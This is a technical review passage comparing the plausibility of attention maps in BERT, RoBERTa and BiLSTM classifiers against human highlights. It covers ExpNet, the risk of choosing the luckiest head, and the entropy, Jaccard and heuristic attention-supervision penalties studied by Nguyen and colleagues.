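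The highlights in this dataset are very short, averaging 1.72 tokens in a sentence of 31, which explains why the scores vary so much between sentences. If one token out of 31 is highlighted, a random map is equally likely to rank it anywhere, and the AUROC has a standard deviation of .30. With two highlighted tokens, it is .21. The spread of the [CLS] rows lies between these values, so it isn't evidence that attention works well for some sentences and badly for others. Single examples also prove little, because a random map would put a lone highlighted token among its top three in about one sentence out of ten, which is often enough to find convincing examples by chance.

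Weighting by the gradient raised the average in every model, most of all in RoBERTa-base. One likely reason is that the gradient reduces the effect of large weights on tokens with tiny value vectors, such as [SEP]. Chen and colleagues do not report how the gradient scores without the attention weights, so the gradient alone may account for most of the improvement.

### Averaged attention on other tasks

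Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, tested BERT-base on movie-review sentences (SST-2), hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain), and ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a collection that linguists have labeled as acceptable or not. One of the methods averaged the attention weights of the last layer and selected the highest-weighted words: 3 per text on SST-2, 15 on CoLA and 9 on HateXplain. These numbers are the average lengths of the rationales in the training data. The random baseline marked each word with a fixed probability. The last column gives the scores of ExpNet, a small network that Mihaila trained to predict the highlights from attention weights:

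| Task | Random words, F1 | Averaged last-layer attention, F1 | ExpNet, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .258 | .327 | .398 |
| CoLA | .387 | .353 | .468 |
| HateXplain | .293 | .362 | .473 |

The paper has probably swapped the random baseline's scores for CoLA and HateXplain. On CoLA, averaged attention found every highlighted word (a recall of 1.000) with a precision of only .214, apparently because the 15 words it selects cover nearly all of most sentences. About 21% of the words must therefore be highlighted. Marking every word gives an F1 of .353, and random marking cannot be expected to beat that, yet the paper reports .387 for it. Swapping the two scores gives .293 for CoLA and .387 for HateXplain, which also fits the precision and recall that Mihaila lists for the baseline.

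After this correction, averaged attention has a lower F1 on HateXplain than random words do because it selects fewer words, which lowers its recall (.271 against .385). Its precision is higher on both HateXplain (.541 against .388) and SST-2 (.364 against .259), where a word it selects is about 1.4 times as likely to be highlighted as a random word. The CoLA score doesn't measure how well attention matches the highlighted words, since any map that selected nearly every word would score about the same.

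Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, averaged BERT's weights over all heads and all layers and took the [CLS] row of the result. They compared it with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of the text, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the actual text. Their AUPRC scores against human rationales were:

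| Dataset | Averaged attention | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | .366 | .296 | .391 |
| Abstracts on cancer research | .554 | .367 | .646 |
| Movie reviews | .176 | .139 | .169 |
| Hummingbird (politeness, sentiment and emotions) | .399 | .506 | .366 |
| e-SNLI | .411 | .477 | .446 |

Averaged attention was the best of the three methods on movie reviews, the worst on e-SNLI and second on the other datasets. Mylonas and colleagues give no scores for random maps, so the table shows only that attention was about as plausible as two much slower methods. Random scores had an AUPRC of .36 on e-SNLI in DeYoung and colleagues' tests. Mylonas and colleagues left out the neutral pairs, so the comparison isn't exact, but .411 is probably not far above chance.

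The last layer, the usual choice, seems to be a poor one. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) measured how well attention in a small ELECTRA model, a relative of BERT with 12 layers of 4 heads, matched highlights in movie reviews. The last layer had an AUROC of .61, while an average over all layers had .68. They also trained XLM-RoBERTa, which has 144 heads, to rate translations and compared its attention with human labels of translation errors. The last layer scored .54 on the source sentence and .50 on the translation, while all layers together scored .62 and .59.

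Whether gradients match the highlights better than attention depends on how researchers use them. In the movie-review experiment, the size of the gradient scored .65, between the two attention averages, while Integrated Gradients scored .53. *AdapLeR* (2022) reports that gradient-based saliency agreed with the highlights better than raw attention did in every layer of a BERT model fine-tuned on movie reviews. For translation errors, *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Treviso, 2021) reports the best results from attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vectors. This method is close to the correction Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, so the result suggests that their correction can also improve plausibility.

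### Spelling mistakes and faster readers

The best scores for raw attention come from Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*. They fine-tuned BERT-base to predict whether a sentence from a scientific paper needs editing. They treated the words that professional editors had deleted or corrected for spelling as the reasons for the edits, so nobody had to highlight words separately. This gave them 1,321 sentences with spelling errors and 6,741 with deletions.

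Ranking words by their last-layer [CLS] weights, summed over all heads, put the misspelled word first in 75.6% of the sentences with spelling errors. Multiplying each word's vector by its gradient put it first in 32.5% of them, or 57.9% if the sign was ignored. For deletions, attention put the deleted word first 41.1% of the time. This figure is somewhat too low because the measure counts every deletion of several words as a miss.

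Stevens and Su's scoring method probably helped with the misspellings. BERT's vocabulary contains few misspelled words, so it usually splits them into several pieces, and the method sums the weights of a word's pieces. A misspelled word in three pieces would have three times the weight of an ordinary word even if [CLS] attended equally to every token. Stevens and Su don't report how equal weights would score. However, they summed the gradient scores the same way, so the splitting alone doesn't explain why attention did better than gradients. The splitting also matters less for deletions, because most deleted words are probably ordinary ones.

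Some plausible maps in the spelling results would be strange explanations. When BERT missed the error and predicted that no editing was needed, the misspelled word still had the highest weight in 60.2% of sentences, compared with 82.4% when BERT was right. A reader would see the misspelled word highlighted as the reason BERT found the sentence acceptable. The weight shows that [CLS] attended to the word, but not which label the word supported.

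Stevens and Su also found that BERT was about 12% more confident in its correct predictions when the editor's words had the highest weights. They take this as a sign that BERT learned to classify sentences somewhat as people do. They also mention a simpler explanation, that obvious errors are easy both to classify and to locate.

Bhan and colleagues tested whether attention maps help people. Employees of a consulting firm each labeled 100 texts, with words shaded blue according to LIME, the related method SHAP, random numbers, or the averaged last-layer [CLS] attention row of DistilBERT. One group judged whether movie reviews were positive, and two groups chose between two film genres.

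| Task | Time with attention | Time with random shading | Accuracy with attention | Accuracy with random shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s | 11.21 s | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.13 s | 8.79 s | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.85 s | 12.28 s | 85.9% | 83.0% |

Attention maps made people significantly faster on the sentiment task and the second genre task, about as fast as LIME and SHAP did. On the first genre task, none of the methods saved time. The maps may have helped by drawing readers' eyes to a few informative words, even if they missed most of the words readers would have highlighted themselves. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that DistilBERT had classified correctly, so the shading never supported a wrong answer. In practice, users would also see maps for wrong predictions.

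### A small network that reads twelve heads

Averaging treats all heads alike, although some may match the highlights much better than others. Mihaila's ExpNet learns how to combine them. For each token $j$ it receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, which are the weight from [CLS] to the token and the weight from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads:

$$f_j = \big[\alpha^{(1)}_{\text{CLS},j}, \dots, \alpha^{(12)}_{\text{CLS},j},\; \alpha^{(1)}_{j,\text{CLS}}, \dots, \alpha^{(12)}_{j,\text{CLS}}\big].$$

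A network with a hidden layer of 16 units turns these numbers into a probability that a person would highlight the token. The network has only 417 parameters, and BERT stays unchanged. Mihaila trained the network on the highlights of two tasks and tested it on the third, so that it could not rely on the habits of one group of annotators. For SST-2 and CoLA, the training highlights came from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but people annotated the test sentences.

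ExpNet's F1 scores on the three tasks (.398, .468 and .473) were higher than those of averaged attention and the twelve other explanation methods in the comparison. On CoLA, precision rose from .214 to .349, and the network still found 71% of the highlighted words.

On the other two tasks, the F1 scores are less convincing because ExpNet gained by marking more words. Its precision was lower than averaged attention's (.285 against .364 on SST-2 and .466 against .541 on HateXplain), but its recall was much higher. Random marking has, on average, a precision equal to the share of words that people highlighted. By that estimate, people highlighted about 26% of the words in SST-2 and 39% in HateXplain, and marking every word would give F1 scores of about .41 and .56, both higher than ExpNet's.

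A method can't raise its AUROC just by marking more words. On this measure, ExpNet scored above .7 on every task, well ahead of the plain attention averages, though some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. ExpNet's lead over the averages, together with the CoLA result, indicates that the 12 heads contain information about the highlighted words that averaging loses. A fixed rule for reading the last layer may therefore underestimate how strongly its attention is related to human reasons.

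ExpNet can predict the words people highlight without explaining BERT's prediction. On HateXplain, it reached an F1 of .503 using only the last-layer attention weights from other tokens to [CLS], which cannot affect the label. It scored lower using only the weights from [CLS] (.484) or both sets together (.473).

### Choosing the best head

A researcher with human highlights could skip the network and look for the single head that matches them best. But the best of many scores is partly the luckiest. Suppose that none of BERT-base's 144 heads has anything to do with the highlights, so that each has a true AUROC of .5, and that each measured score contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of .03. The highest of 144 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The best head would then score about

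$$.5 + 2.6 \times .03 \approx .58 .$$

This is higher than the score of the [CLS] row in any of the four news-bias models, although the head is useless. Noise of .03 is realistic, because a test on 87 sentences has a standard error of .03 if a head's AUROC varies between sentences with a standard deviation of .28, as it did for RoBERTa on the news sentences. The heads' scores are not independent, since they come from the same texts, and this usually lowers the maximum somewhat. The maximum rises as a researcher tries more heads, layers and ways of reading them.

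The remedy is to choose the head on one set of texts and report its score on another. A useless head that got .58 by luck on the first set would score .5 on average on the second.

Luck can't explain all the differences between heads. Fernandes and colleagues scored all 48 heads of their movie-review model against the human highlights, and the best one had an AUROC of .75, compared with .61 for the last layer. For the best head to get that far above .5 by chance, the noise in the scores would have to be about .11. On translation errors, the best of 144 heads scored .67 on the source sentence and .66 on the translation, compared with .54 and .50 for the last layer. Fernandes and colleagues seem to have chosen and scored these heads on the same texts, so the best heads' scores are probably a little too high, but most of their advantage over the last layer should be real.

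They also chose heads without using human highlights. They trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions, using the first model's attention map as a guide, and adjusted each head's weight in the map to improve the imitation. Most heads got a weight of zero. On movie reviews, the resulting map scored .73, almost as much as the best head. On translations, it scored .66 for the source but only .60 for the translation. Because this method doesn't use the human highlights to choose heads, it avoids picking a head that matched them best by luck.

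Mylonas and colleagues used a deletion test to choose among 784 ways of reading BERT's attention, including single heads, single layers, averages and products. To score a reading, they replaced each token in turn with a marker for unknown words and measured the change in the predicted probability, giving more weight to changes for high-ranked tokens. Using one reading for the whole dataset raised AUPRC from .399 to .483 on Hummingbird and from .411 to .510 on e-SNLI, but by less than .01 on the other three datasets.

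Choosing a new reading for each text gave lower AUPRC on four of the five datasets than choosing one for all texts, even though it fitted the deletion test better. Mylonas and colleagues also looked for the reading with the highest AUPRC on each text. An average over heads was best in 27% of cases, and most head positions were each best in 5% to 7%. One would expect such an even spread if chance largely decided which head best matched a particular text. It does not support searching through the heads for each text to find one that looks right.

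Studies that use attention for other purposes have selected heads more carefully. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) used newly generated sentence pairs to choose heads for recognizing ungrammatical sentences, then tested those heads on a benchmark that contained none of the pairs. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024), which used attention to estimate how reliable a language model's answers are, found that heads ranked similarly on two separate parts of the data. It still averaged the ten best heads, because which head ranked first depended too much on noise. That study used decoders, but averaging a few heads that did well on separate data would be just as easy with BERT.

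### Supervised attention in the news-bias models

Chen and colleagues also trained a second version of each news-bias model with attention supervision, to see what happens when plausibility changes. They added a penalty to the loss for differences between the last-layer [CLS] row and the highlights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar a_i - r_i)^2 .$$

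Here $r_i$ is 1 for highlighted tokens and 0 for the rest, and $\bar a_i$ is the attention weight rescaled so that the smallest weight in the row becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. They set $\lambda$ to .5.

In the RoBERTa models, the AUROC of the [CLS] row rose from .492 to .575 (base) and from .470 to .512 (large). In the BERT models it fell from .523 to .476 and from .554 to .487, even though the penalty applied to this row. F1 on the bias label fell slightly in three of the four models and rose from .849 to .863 in RoBERTa-large.

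The form of the penalty may be part of the reason. In a sentence of 31 tokens with two highlighted, a row that peaks on one wrong token and is close to 0 everywhere else has a penalty of 3/31, or about .10. A row with 1 on both highlighted tokens and about .4 on the others has a penalty of about .15, even though it ranks both highlighted tokens above all the others. With so few highlighted tokens, the model can reduce the penalty substantially just by concentrating its attention, wherever it puts the peak.

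Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from eight values on validation sentences, using BERT-base and the gradient-weighted map. Supervision raised the map's AUROC from .623 to .658 on those sentences but lowered it from .583 to .566 on the test sentences. The validation gain may have been noise, since picking the best of eight settings can select for chance, as picking the best of 144 heads can, though on a smaller scale.

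### Patching heads in the news-bias models

To find out which heads the models depended on, Chen and colleagues used head patching. They replaced the highlighted words with BERT's [MASK] token and trained a new linear classifier on the final [CLS] vectors, so all models had the same kind of output. Then they ran each masked sentence again, but gave one head the output it had produced on the original sentence. The more this changed the average predicted probability, the higher they ranked the head.

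Next they restored the top 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 heads together. They measured the gap between the average probability of "biased" for biased sentences and for unbiased ones. Retention is the gap with the restored heads divided by the gap on the original sentences:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{gap on masked text with } k \text{ heads restored}}{|\text{gap on original text}|} .$$

| Model | Best AUROC of any map | Gap on original text | Retention, 10 heads | Retention, 30 heads |
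|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .583 | .306 | .29 | .57 |
| BERT-base, supervised | .566 | .120 | .24 | .57 |
| BERT-large | .621 | .016 | .29 | .92 |
| BERT-large, supervised | .535 | .063 | .08 | .41 |
| RoBERTa-base | .687 | .126 | .00 | .29 |
| RoBERTa-base, supervised | .674 | .087 | .19 | .49 |
| RoBERTa-large | .620 | .047 | .02 | .07 |
| RoBERTa-large, supervised | .661 | .071 | .01 | .03 |

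In BERT-base, restoring 30 of the 144 heads recovered a little more than half of the gap. Chen and colleagues also ran the reverse test, putting head outputs from the masked sentence into a run on the original one. Replacing the top head left the gap almost unchanged at .305, while replacing the top 10 reduced it to .248 and replacing the top 30 reduced it to .083. The evidence from the highlighted words therefore reaches the classifier through many heads, and a map of any one head would cover only a small part of it.

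Restoring only the top head in BERT-base gave a retention of .18, which probably overstates that head's contribution. Removing the head had almost no effect, so most of the .18 may come from other signs of bias that remain in the masked sentences. A score with no heads restored would settle this, but the paper does not report one.

Standard BERT-large has the highest retention in the table, .92, but this is a fraction of a very small gap. The new linear classifier gave biased and unbiased sentences average probabilities only .016 apart, although the model's own classifier had an F1 of .812. We can therefore learn little from the patching about how BERT-large made its predictions. RoBERTa-base shows why both tests are useful. Replacing its top 10 heads reduced the gap from .126 to .009, but restoring only those heads recovered almost nothing, so they seem to be necessary but depend on other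 heads to have an effect. RoBERTa-large's low retention may be partly because 30 heads are only 8% of the 384 in a large model, compared with 21% of those in a base model.

Across the eight models, Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between plausibility and retention. Standard RoBERTa-base had the most plausible map and a retention of .29, while BERT-base had a less plausible map and a retention of .57. They acknowledge that eight models from two families are too few to rule out a relationship. The best map was gradient-weighted in every case, so the comparison doesn't involve raw attention. Retention also measures how few heads can carry the signal, and a model could use a hundred heads and still rely on exactly the words its map highlights.

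Mylonas and colleagues compared different maps of the same model and found a much closer connection. Across the methods for explaining BERT's predictions, the correlation between the deletion-test score and AUPRC was .96 on HateXplain and between .51 and .77 on the other four datasets. The high correlation on HateXplain makes sense because a slur is often both the word people highlight and the word whose removal changes the prediction. For a classifier that relies on such words, human highlights can help identify the more faithful of several maps. Using them would lead to the wrong choice for a classifier that had learned a shortcut, like the one in the first section that relied on "plot".

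## Why attention-supervision experiments used recurrent encoders, and what they found

The penalty that Chen and colleagues added to BERT's training loss did not make its raw attention more plausible, but similar penalties had already worked in simpler models. A group at IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes, France, published three papers on the plausibility of attention in BiLSTMs with a single attention layer, one each year from 2021 to 2023. It reposted the first and third as preprints in 2025. The group wanted to show people why a system links two texts, so it measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

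### Supervised attention before 2021

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a BiLSTM to recognize the sentiment of one entity in a sentence toward another. In "I respect my collaborator", the sentiment is positive, and human annotators highlighted "respect" as the rationale. The training target gave equal weight to each highlighted word, and the loss penalized the KL divergence between this target and the model's attention. Performance rose by 4 to 8 points, and a small number of highlighted examples were enough for half of the gain.

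Unlike the IRISA group, they also tested faithfulness. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and noted which replacement lowered the model's confidence most. Then they ranked the words from most to least attention and counted how many came before that one. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the model relied on. Training with short rationales corrected this, so supervision can make an attention map more faithful if it leads the model to use the highlighted words.

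Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked crowd workers to judge the maps directly. Their movie-review classifiers put weights on whole sentences and used a convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighboring words and is not recurrent. One classifier learned its weights only from the review labels, and the other also learned from sentences that people had marked as reasons. The workers saw each model's top three sentences for 166 reviews that both models classified correctly. They preferred the sentences from the model trained with marked reasons for 43% of the reviews and those from the other model for 20%, and found the two equally good for 36%.

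On a few reviews that both models got wrong, the supervised model's sentences tended to support the wrong label, while the unsupervised model's more often supported the right one. Strout and colleagues consider this sample too small for a conclusion. If the pattern holds, supervision makes wrong predictions look better justified, and a comparison limited to correct predictions cannot show this effect.

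### Attention and word similarity on e-SNLI

In the 2021 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether attention trained without highlights picks the words that annotators highlighted in e-SNLI. One BiLSTM reads the premise and the hypothesis separately. The attention layer then compares each hidden vector $h_i$ in one sentence with the final vector $\bar h$ of the other:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot \bar h)}{\sum_k \exp(h_k \cdot \bar h)} .$$

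The model combines the weighted sum with the sentence's own final BiLSTM vector before it classifies the pair, so the classifier also receives information that bypasses the attention weights.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this attention with a heuristic that needs no trained classifier. It scores each word $w_i$ by its similarity to the words $v_j$ of the other sentence:

$$s(w_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{v_j \notin S} \text{similarity}(w_i, v_j)\Big) .$$

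Here $S$ is a list of common words, such as "the", that the heuristic ignores, and $\sigma$ rescales the scores in each sentence to run from 0 to 1. Similarity is the cosine between two word vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. These vectors are the inputs to the BiLSTM, so they contain no information from neighboring words.

The heuristic favors words that occur in both sentences, although the e-SNLI instructions discouraged annotators from highlighting repeated words. Its scores still correlated with the human highlights at .52 over all words, though the match varied widely between sentence pairs. The correlation probably arises partly because both favor the same parts of speech. Nouns, verbs and adjectives make up about 73% of the highlighted words in the test set.

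To compare attention with the heuristic, Nguyen and colleagues treated the heuristic as the correct answer. They counted every word with a heuristic score above a cutoff as important, and computed how well the human highlights and the model's attention identified these words. They used entailment pairs only, where similar words are most likely to explain the label. The AUROC scores were:

| Cutoff on the heuristic | Human highlights | Model attention |
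|---|---|---|
| .4 | .380 | .343 |
| .5 | .634 | .522 |
| .6 | .636 | .527 |
| .7 | .648 | .557 |
| .8 | .645 | .571 |
| .9 | .627 | .555 |

The human highlights agree with the heuristic better than attention does in every row, and Nguyen and colleagues report the same for 85% of the cutoffs they tried. They write that attention did better for cutoffs between .42 and .50, but in the table the human highlights score higher at .5. The first row is also odd, because both scores are below the .5 of a random map and the score for the human highlights jumps from .380 to .634 at the next cutoff.

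The table uses the heuristic as the reference, so it does not show directly whether the heuristic matches people better than attention does. The 2022 paper compared both with human highlights on a similar model, and the heuristic matched them slightly better, with an AUROC of .686 versus .648 for attention.

Based on example maps, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor match to attention falling mostly on determiners ("the", "a"), punctuation and other words that tell a reader little. Annotators rarely highlight such words, so a model that consistently gave them the most weight should have an AUROC below .5, not .648. The two models may differ, since the later one has no path that bypasses the attention weights. Attention in the 2021 model may also have been more scattered than misdirected, with substantial weights on unimportant words but somewhat larger ones on the highlighted words.

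### Filtering by part of speech

If annotators mostly highlight nouns, verbs and adjectives, one can improve a map by removing everything else. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, in *Filtrage et régularisation pour améliorer la plausibilité des poids d’attention* (2022), tried this in two ways. They defined a mask $m_i$ that is 0 for nouns, verbs and adjectives and $-\infty$ for all other words. If $a_i$ is a word's score before the softmax and $\alpha_i$ its attention weight, the two filtered maps are

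$$\alpha_i^{\text{after}} = \text{softmax}(\alpha_i + m_i), \qquad \alpha_i^{\text{during}} = \text{softmax}(a_i + m_i) .$$

Both give the masked words a weight of exactly 0. The first changes the map of a finished model. The second is part of the model, which has to learn to classify with attention on the remaining words only. Measured against the human highlights on entailment and contradiction pairs, the scores were:

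| Map | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | .500 |
| Attention | .648 |
| Word-similarity heuristic | .686 |
| Attention, filtered after training | .717 |
| Attention, filtered during training | .726 |

Filtering after training changes only the displayed attention map, not the model's predictions or actual weights. The gain from .648 to .717 therefore reflects which parts of speech annotators highlight and is not new evidence about the model. A map with equal weights on all nouns, verbs and adjectives would show how much the filter achieves by itself, but the paper doesn't include one.

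Filtering during training changes the model, but accuracy fell only from 80% to 79.6%. The BiLSTM still processes every word, so it can carry information from masked words to positions that the filter allows. A filtered map cannot highlight "nobody", "not" or "two", even when one of them decides the label. A model that uses "nobody" to recognize contradictions would have to attend to a neighboring noun or verb instead, much as Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM did with the hidden pronouns.

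Nguyen and colleagues also measured how strongly the output responds to a change in each word's input vector. This gradient map was more plausible than unfiltered attention, and after filtering by part of speech it was about as plausible as filtered attention. The paper's claim that its methods outperform gradients therefore holds only for unfiltered gradients.

### Penalizing spread-out attention

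The filter requires someone to decide in advance which parts of speech matter. The 2022 paper's second method only encourages attention to settle on a few words, whatever they are. It adds the entropy of the weights to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and highest when all words have equal weights. Equal weights on $N$ words have an entropy of $\log N$, so $e^H$ gives a rough idea of how many words share the attention, assuming natural logarithms. The table adds this number to the published results:

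| λ | Entropy | Words sharing the attention | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 6.9 | 78.6% | .643 | .710 |
| .001 | 1.86 | 6.4 | 78.9% | .672 | .717 |
| .005 | 1.06 | 2.9 | 78.5% | .721 | .725 |
| .006 | .93 | 2.5 | 78.6% | .727 | .722 |
| .007 | .28 | 1.3 | 77.4% | .698 | .693 |
| .008 | .06 | 1.1 | 76.4% | .648 | .584 |
| .009 | .07 | 1.1 | 76.3% | .688 | .607 |
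| .010 | .0004 | 1.0 | 75.9% | .557 | .551 |

At $\lambda = .006$, attention covers two or three words instead of seven and is as plausible as filtered attention, with no loss of accuracy. Filtering no longer helps, so the penalty seems to have moved attention to nouns, verbs and adjectives without using part-of-speech information. This is better evidence about the model than the filter provides, because the model learned which words to keep.

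The useful range of $\lambda$ is narrow. Between .006 and .007, the attention collapses to little more than one word, and both accuracy and plausibility start to fall. Each row comes from a single training run. The score rises from .648 to .688 between .008 and .009 even though the entropies are nearly identical, which suggests that chance can move it by several hundredths, so the exact best value of $\lambda$ means little. The improvement from .643 to .727 is larger and part of a steady rise over the first four rows.

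### The three penalties of 2023

The 2023 paper put entropy and two other penalties into one framework. Nguyen and colleagues trained BiLSTM classifiers with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

and varied $\lambda$ from 0 to .1. Besides e-SNLI, they used HateXplain and Yelp-Hat, about 3,500 restaurant reviews in which people highlighted the parts that justified a favorable or unfavorable label. The classifier now received only the weighted sums, one for each sentence in e-SNLI and one for the whole text in the other two datasets.

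The first penalty is entropy again, but with a logarithm whose base is the text length $L$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \hat\alpha_i \log_L \hat\alpha_i .$$

Equal weights now have an entropy of 1 in a text of any length, so long reviews don't receive a larger penalty for having more words. The map of "the plot was painfully dull" from the first section, with weights of .30, .10, .25, .15 and .20, has an entropy of .96. With .90 on one word and .025 on each of the others, the entropy would be .29 whether the .90 falls on "dull" or on "the", so the penalty pushes the model to concentrate its weights but not on any particular word.

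The second penalty uses the human rationales. A rationale has a 1 for every highlighted word, but softmax weights sum to 1, so two highlighted words can have at most .5 each if they share the attention equally. Nguyen and colleagues report that supervising the softmax weights directly did not work in their models, although Zhong and colleagues had done so successfully with a target that also summed to 1. They instead passed each score $\hat a_i$ through a sigmoid, which turns it into a number $\hat\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 without regard to the other words. Then they compared these numbers with the human rationale $\alpha$:

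$$J = \frac{\sum_i \hat\beta_i \alpha_i}{\sum_i \hat\beta_i + \sum_i \alpha_i - \sum_i \hat\beta_i \alpha_i} .$$

This is a graded form of the Jaccard index, or intersection over union. If a person highlights "painfully dull" in a five-word sentence and every $\hat\beta_i$ is .5, $J$ is 1/3.5, or .29. If the two highlighted words have .9 and the other three have .1, $J$ is 1.8/2.3, or .78. The classifier still uses the softmax weights, so the sigmoid values enter only the penalty.

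The paper gives $J$ itself as the loss, but minimizing $J$ would push attention away from the highlighted words. Supervision made the maps more plausible, so the experiments presumably used a reversed version such as $1 - J$.

Nguyen and colleagues chose this measure because people highlight few words, and an ordinary loss would mostly reward low values on all the others. The squared-error penalty that Chen and colleagues later used on BERT has this problem. In the earlier example of a 31-token sentence, it gave a lower loss to a map that peaked on one wrong token than to one that ranked both highlighted tokens first. The Jaccard loss, $1 - J$, reverses that order. It is close to 1 for the wrong map and $1 - 2/13.6$, or .85, for the better one, which has 1 on the highlighted tokens and .4 on the rest. The choice of penalty may therefore explain part of the difference between the BiLSTM and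 BERT results.

The third method, which Nguyen and colleagues call semi-supervision, replaces the human rationale with an automatic one. The heuristic map $\tilde\alpha$ has weights only on nouns, verbs and adjectives, apart from a short list of common words such as auxiliary verbs. In e-SNLI, the weights depend on similarity to the other sentence, as in 2021. In the two classification datasets, they depend on how often annotators highlighted the word anywhere in the data. The penalty is the KL divergence

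$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \sum_i \tilde\alpha_i\,(\log \tilde\alpha_i - \log \hat\alpha_i) .$$

For classification, this method still needs human highlights to count the words. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a dictionary of sentiment words instead.

### Results on three datasets

With one BiLSTM layer, supervision made attention more plausible on all three datasets, as measured by AUPRC. It reduced the F-score on e-SNLI but not on HateXplain or Yelp-Hat. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the annotation instructions. If annotators avoid repeated words, supervision moves attention away from words that help the model recognize that two sentences describe the same thing.

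The gains also leveled off on e-SNLI, where attention did not become more similar to the highlights once $\lambda$ exceeded .06. In one pair, the premise describes two children lying on a rug with wooden bricks between them, and the hypothesis is "Two children are on a rug". Even at $\lambda = .1$, the supervised map left out "two" and "on" in the hypothesis, both of which the annotators had highlighted.

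Entropy regularization also raised plausibility, but too large a $\lambda$ quickly hurt the classifier. At $\lambda = .06$, the F-score for the dataset dropped from .815 to about .793. At that setting, the strongest attention in the same pair fell on "rug" in the hypothesis and on "with", an uninformative word, in the premise. The paper first reports an improvement from regularization on Yelp-Hat but later says there was none.

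The heuristic had little effect on HateXplain but helped on Yelp-Hat and e-SNLI without lowering the F-score. On Yelp-Hat, it produced more plausible maps than supervision with the actual highlights. A likely reason is that words such as "awful" express an opinion in almost any restaurant review, so a count of highlighted words identifies them well. In HateXplain, the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The heuristic maps had an AUPRC of .655 on Yelp-Hat and .522 on HateXplain, and the models' plausibility approached these scores but would not usually exceed them, since the models were trained to imitate those maps.

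Supervision greatly improved performance for Zhong and colleagues, but at best left it unchanged for Nguyen and colleagues. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues had about 2,450 training examples with a sentiment relation in one dataset and about 700 in the other, compared with 549,367 pairs in e-SNLI. Highlights indicate which words a model should learn from, which helps most when there are too few labels for the model to learn this without them.

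None of these results shows that the new maps are more faithful. Nguyen and colleagues start from Jain and Wallace's finding that attention can change while the prediction stays the same, and treat it as an opportunity to select a plausible map. If a model keeps its predictions when a penalty moves its attention, it may have started to rely on the highlighted words, or it may still rely on the same words as before and carry their information to the highlighted positions. A deletion test before and after supervision would help distinguish these cases.

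### Which words the penalties added or removed

Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many words each map selected correctly. They rescaled each text's weights to run from 0 to 1 and selected words above .5. The five-word map becomes 1, 0, .75, .25 and .50, which selects "the" and "was". Besides recall, they reported specificity, the share of unhighlighted words that the map leaves out. In this example, recall is 0, and specificity is 1/3 because the map leaves out only "plot" among the three unhighlighted words.

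The paper says that entropy regularization raised recall and lowered specificity, and concludes that the model became more cautious and ignored some plausible words. The definitions imply the opposite. Higher recall means that the map selects more of the highlighted words, and lower specificity means that it also selects more of the words that nobody highlighted.

The example maps fit the conclusion better than they fit the reported measures. Those maps lose words one after another as $\lambda$ grows, which should lower recall and raise specificity. The paper may have swapped the two measures in its text or plots. According to the paper, supervision has the reverse effect, adding more correct words but also more wrong ones, and the possible swap makes that claim uncertain too. The AUPRC results are unaffected because they don't depend on this cutoff.

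### More BiLSTM layers

In the last experiment of the 2023 paper, Nguyen and colleagues stacked one, three or five BiLSTM layers below the same attention layer. Each additional BiLSTM reads the hidden vectors of the one below it, so its own vectors contain more context.

Plausibility fell as the encoder grew deeper, with all three penalties and on all three datasets, while classification improved. The number of layers mattered more than the choice of penalty. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list them, so the size of the drop is hard to state precisely.

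Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a deep encoder keeps what is useful for the label and loses what distinguishes one word from another. In the extreme case, every position would have the same hidden vector $h$, so all scores would be equal and each of the $L$ words would have a weight of $1/L$. A penalty could not change these weights without first changing the hidden vectors.

Plausibility could also fall even if the vectors stayed distinct. If a deep encoder carries enough evidence for the label to every position, the classifier works wherever the attention falls, so training on labels doesn't push attention toward "dull" rather than "was". Serrano and Smith's finding that recurrent encoders spread evidence over many positions supports this account, but the account doesn't explain why direct supervision also became less effective. The vectors becoming alike explains that better.

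### The reasons for using recurrent encoders

The 2023 paper gives two reasons for using recurrent encoders. First, attention over these encoders is among the most studied cases in language processing and also the most disputed as a source of explanations. Second, the group had already tried BERT-like models in preliminary experiments, which showed "little hope in finding a single layer or head to provide plausible explanations".

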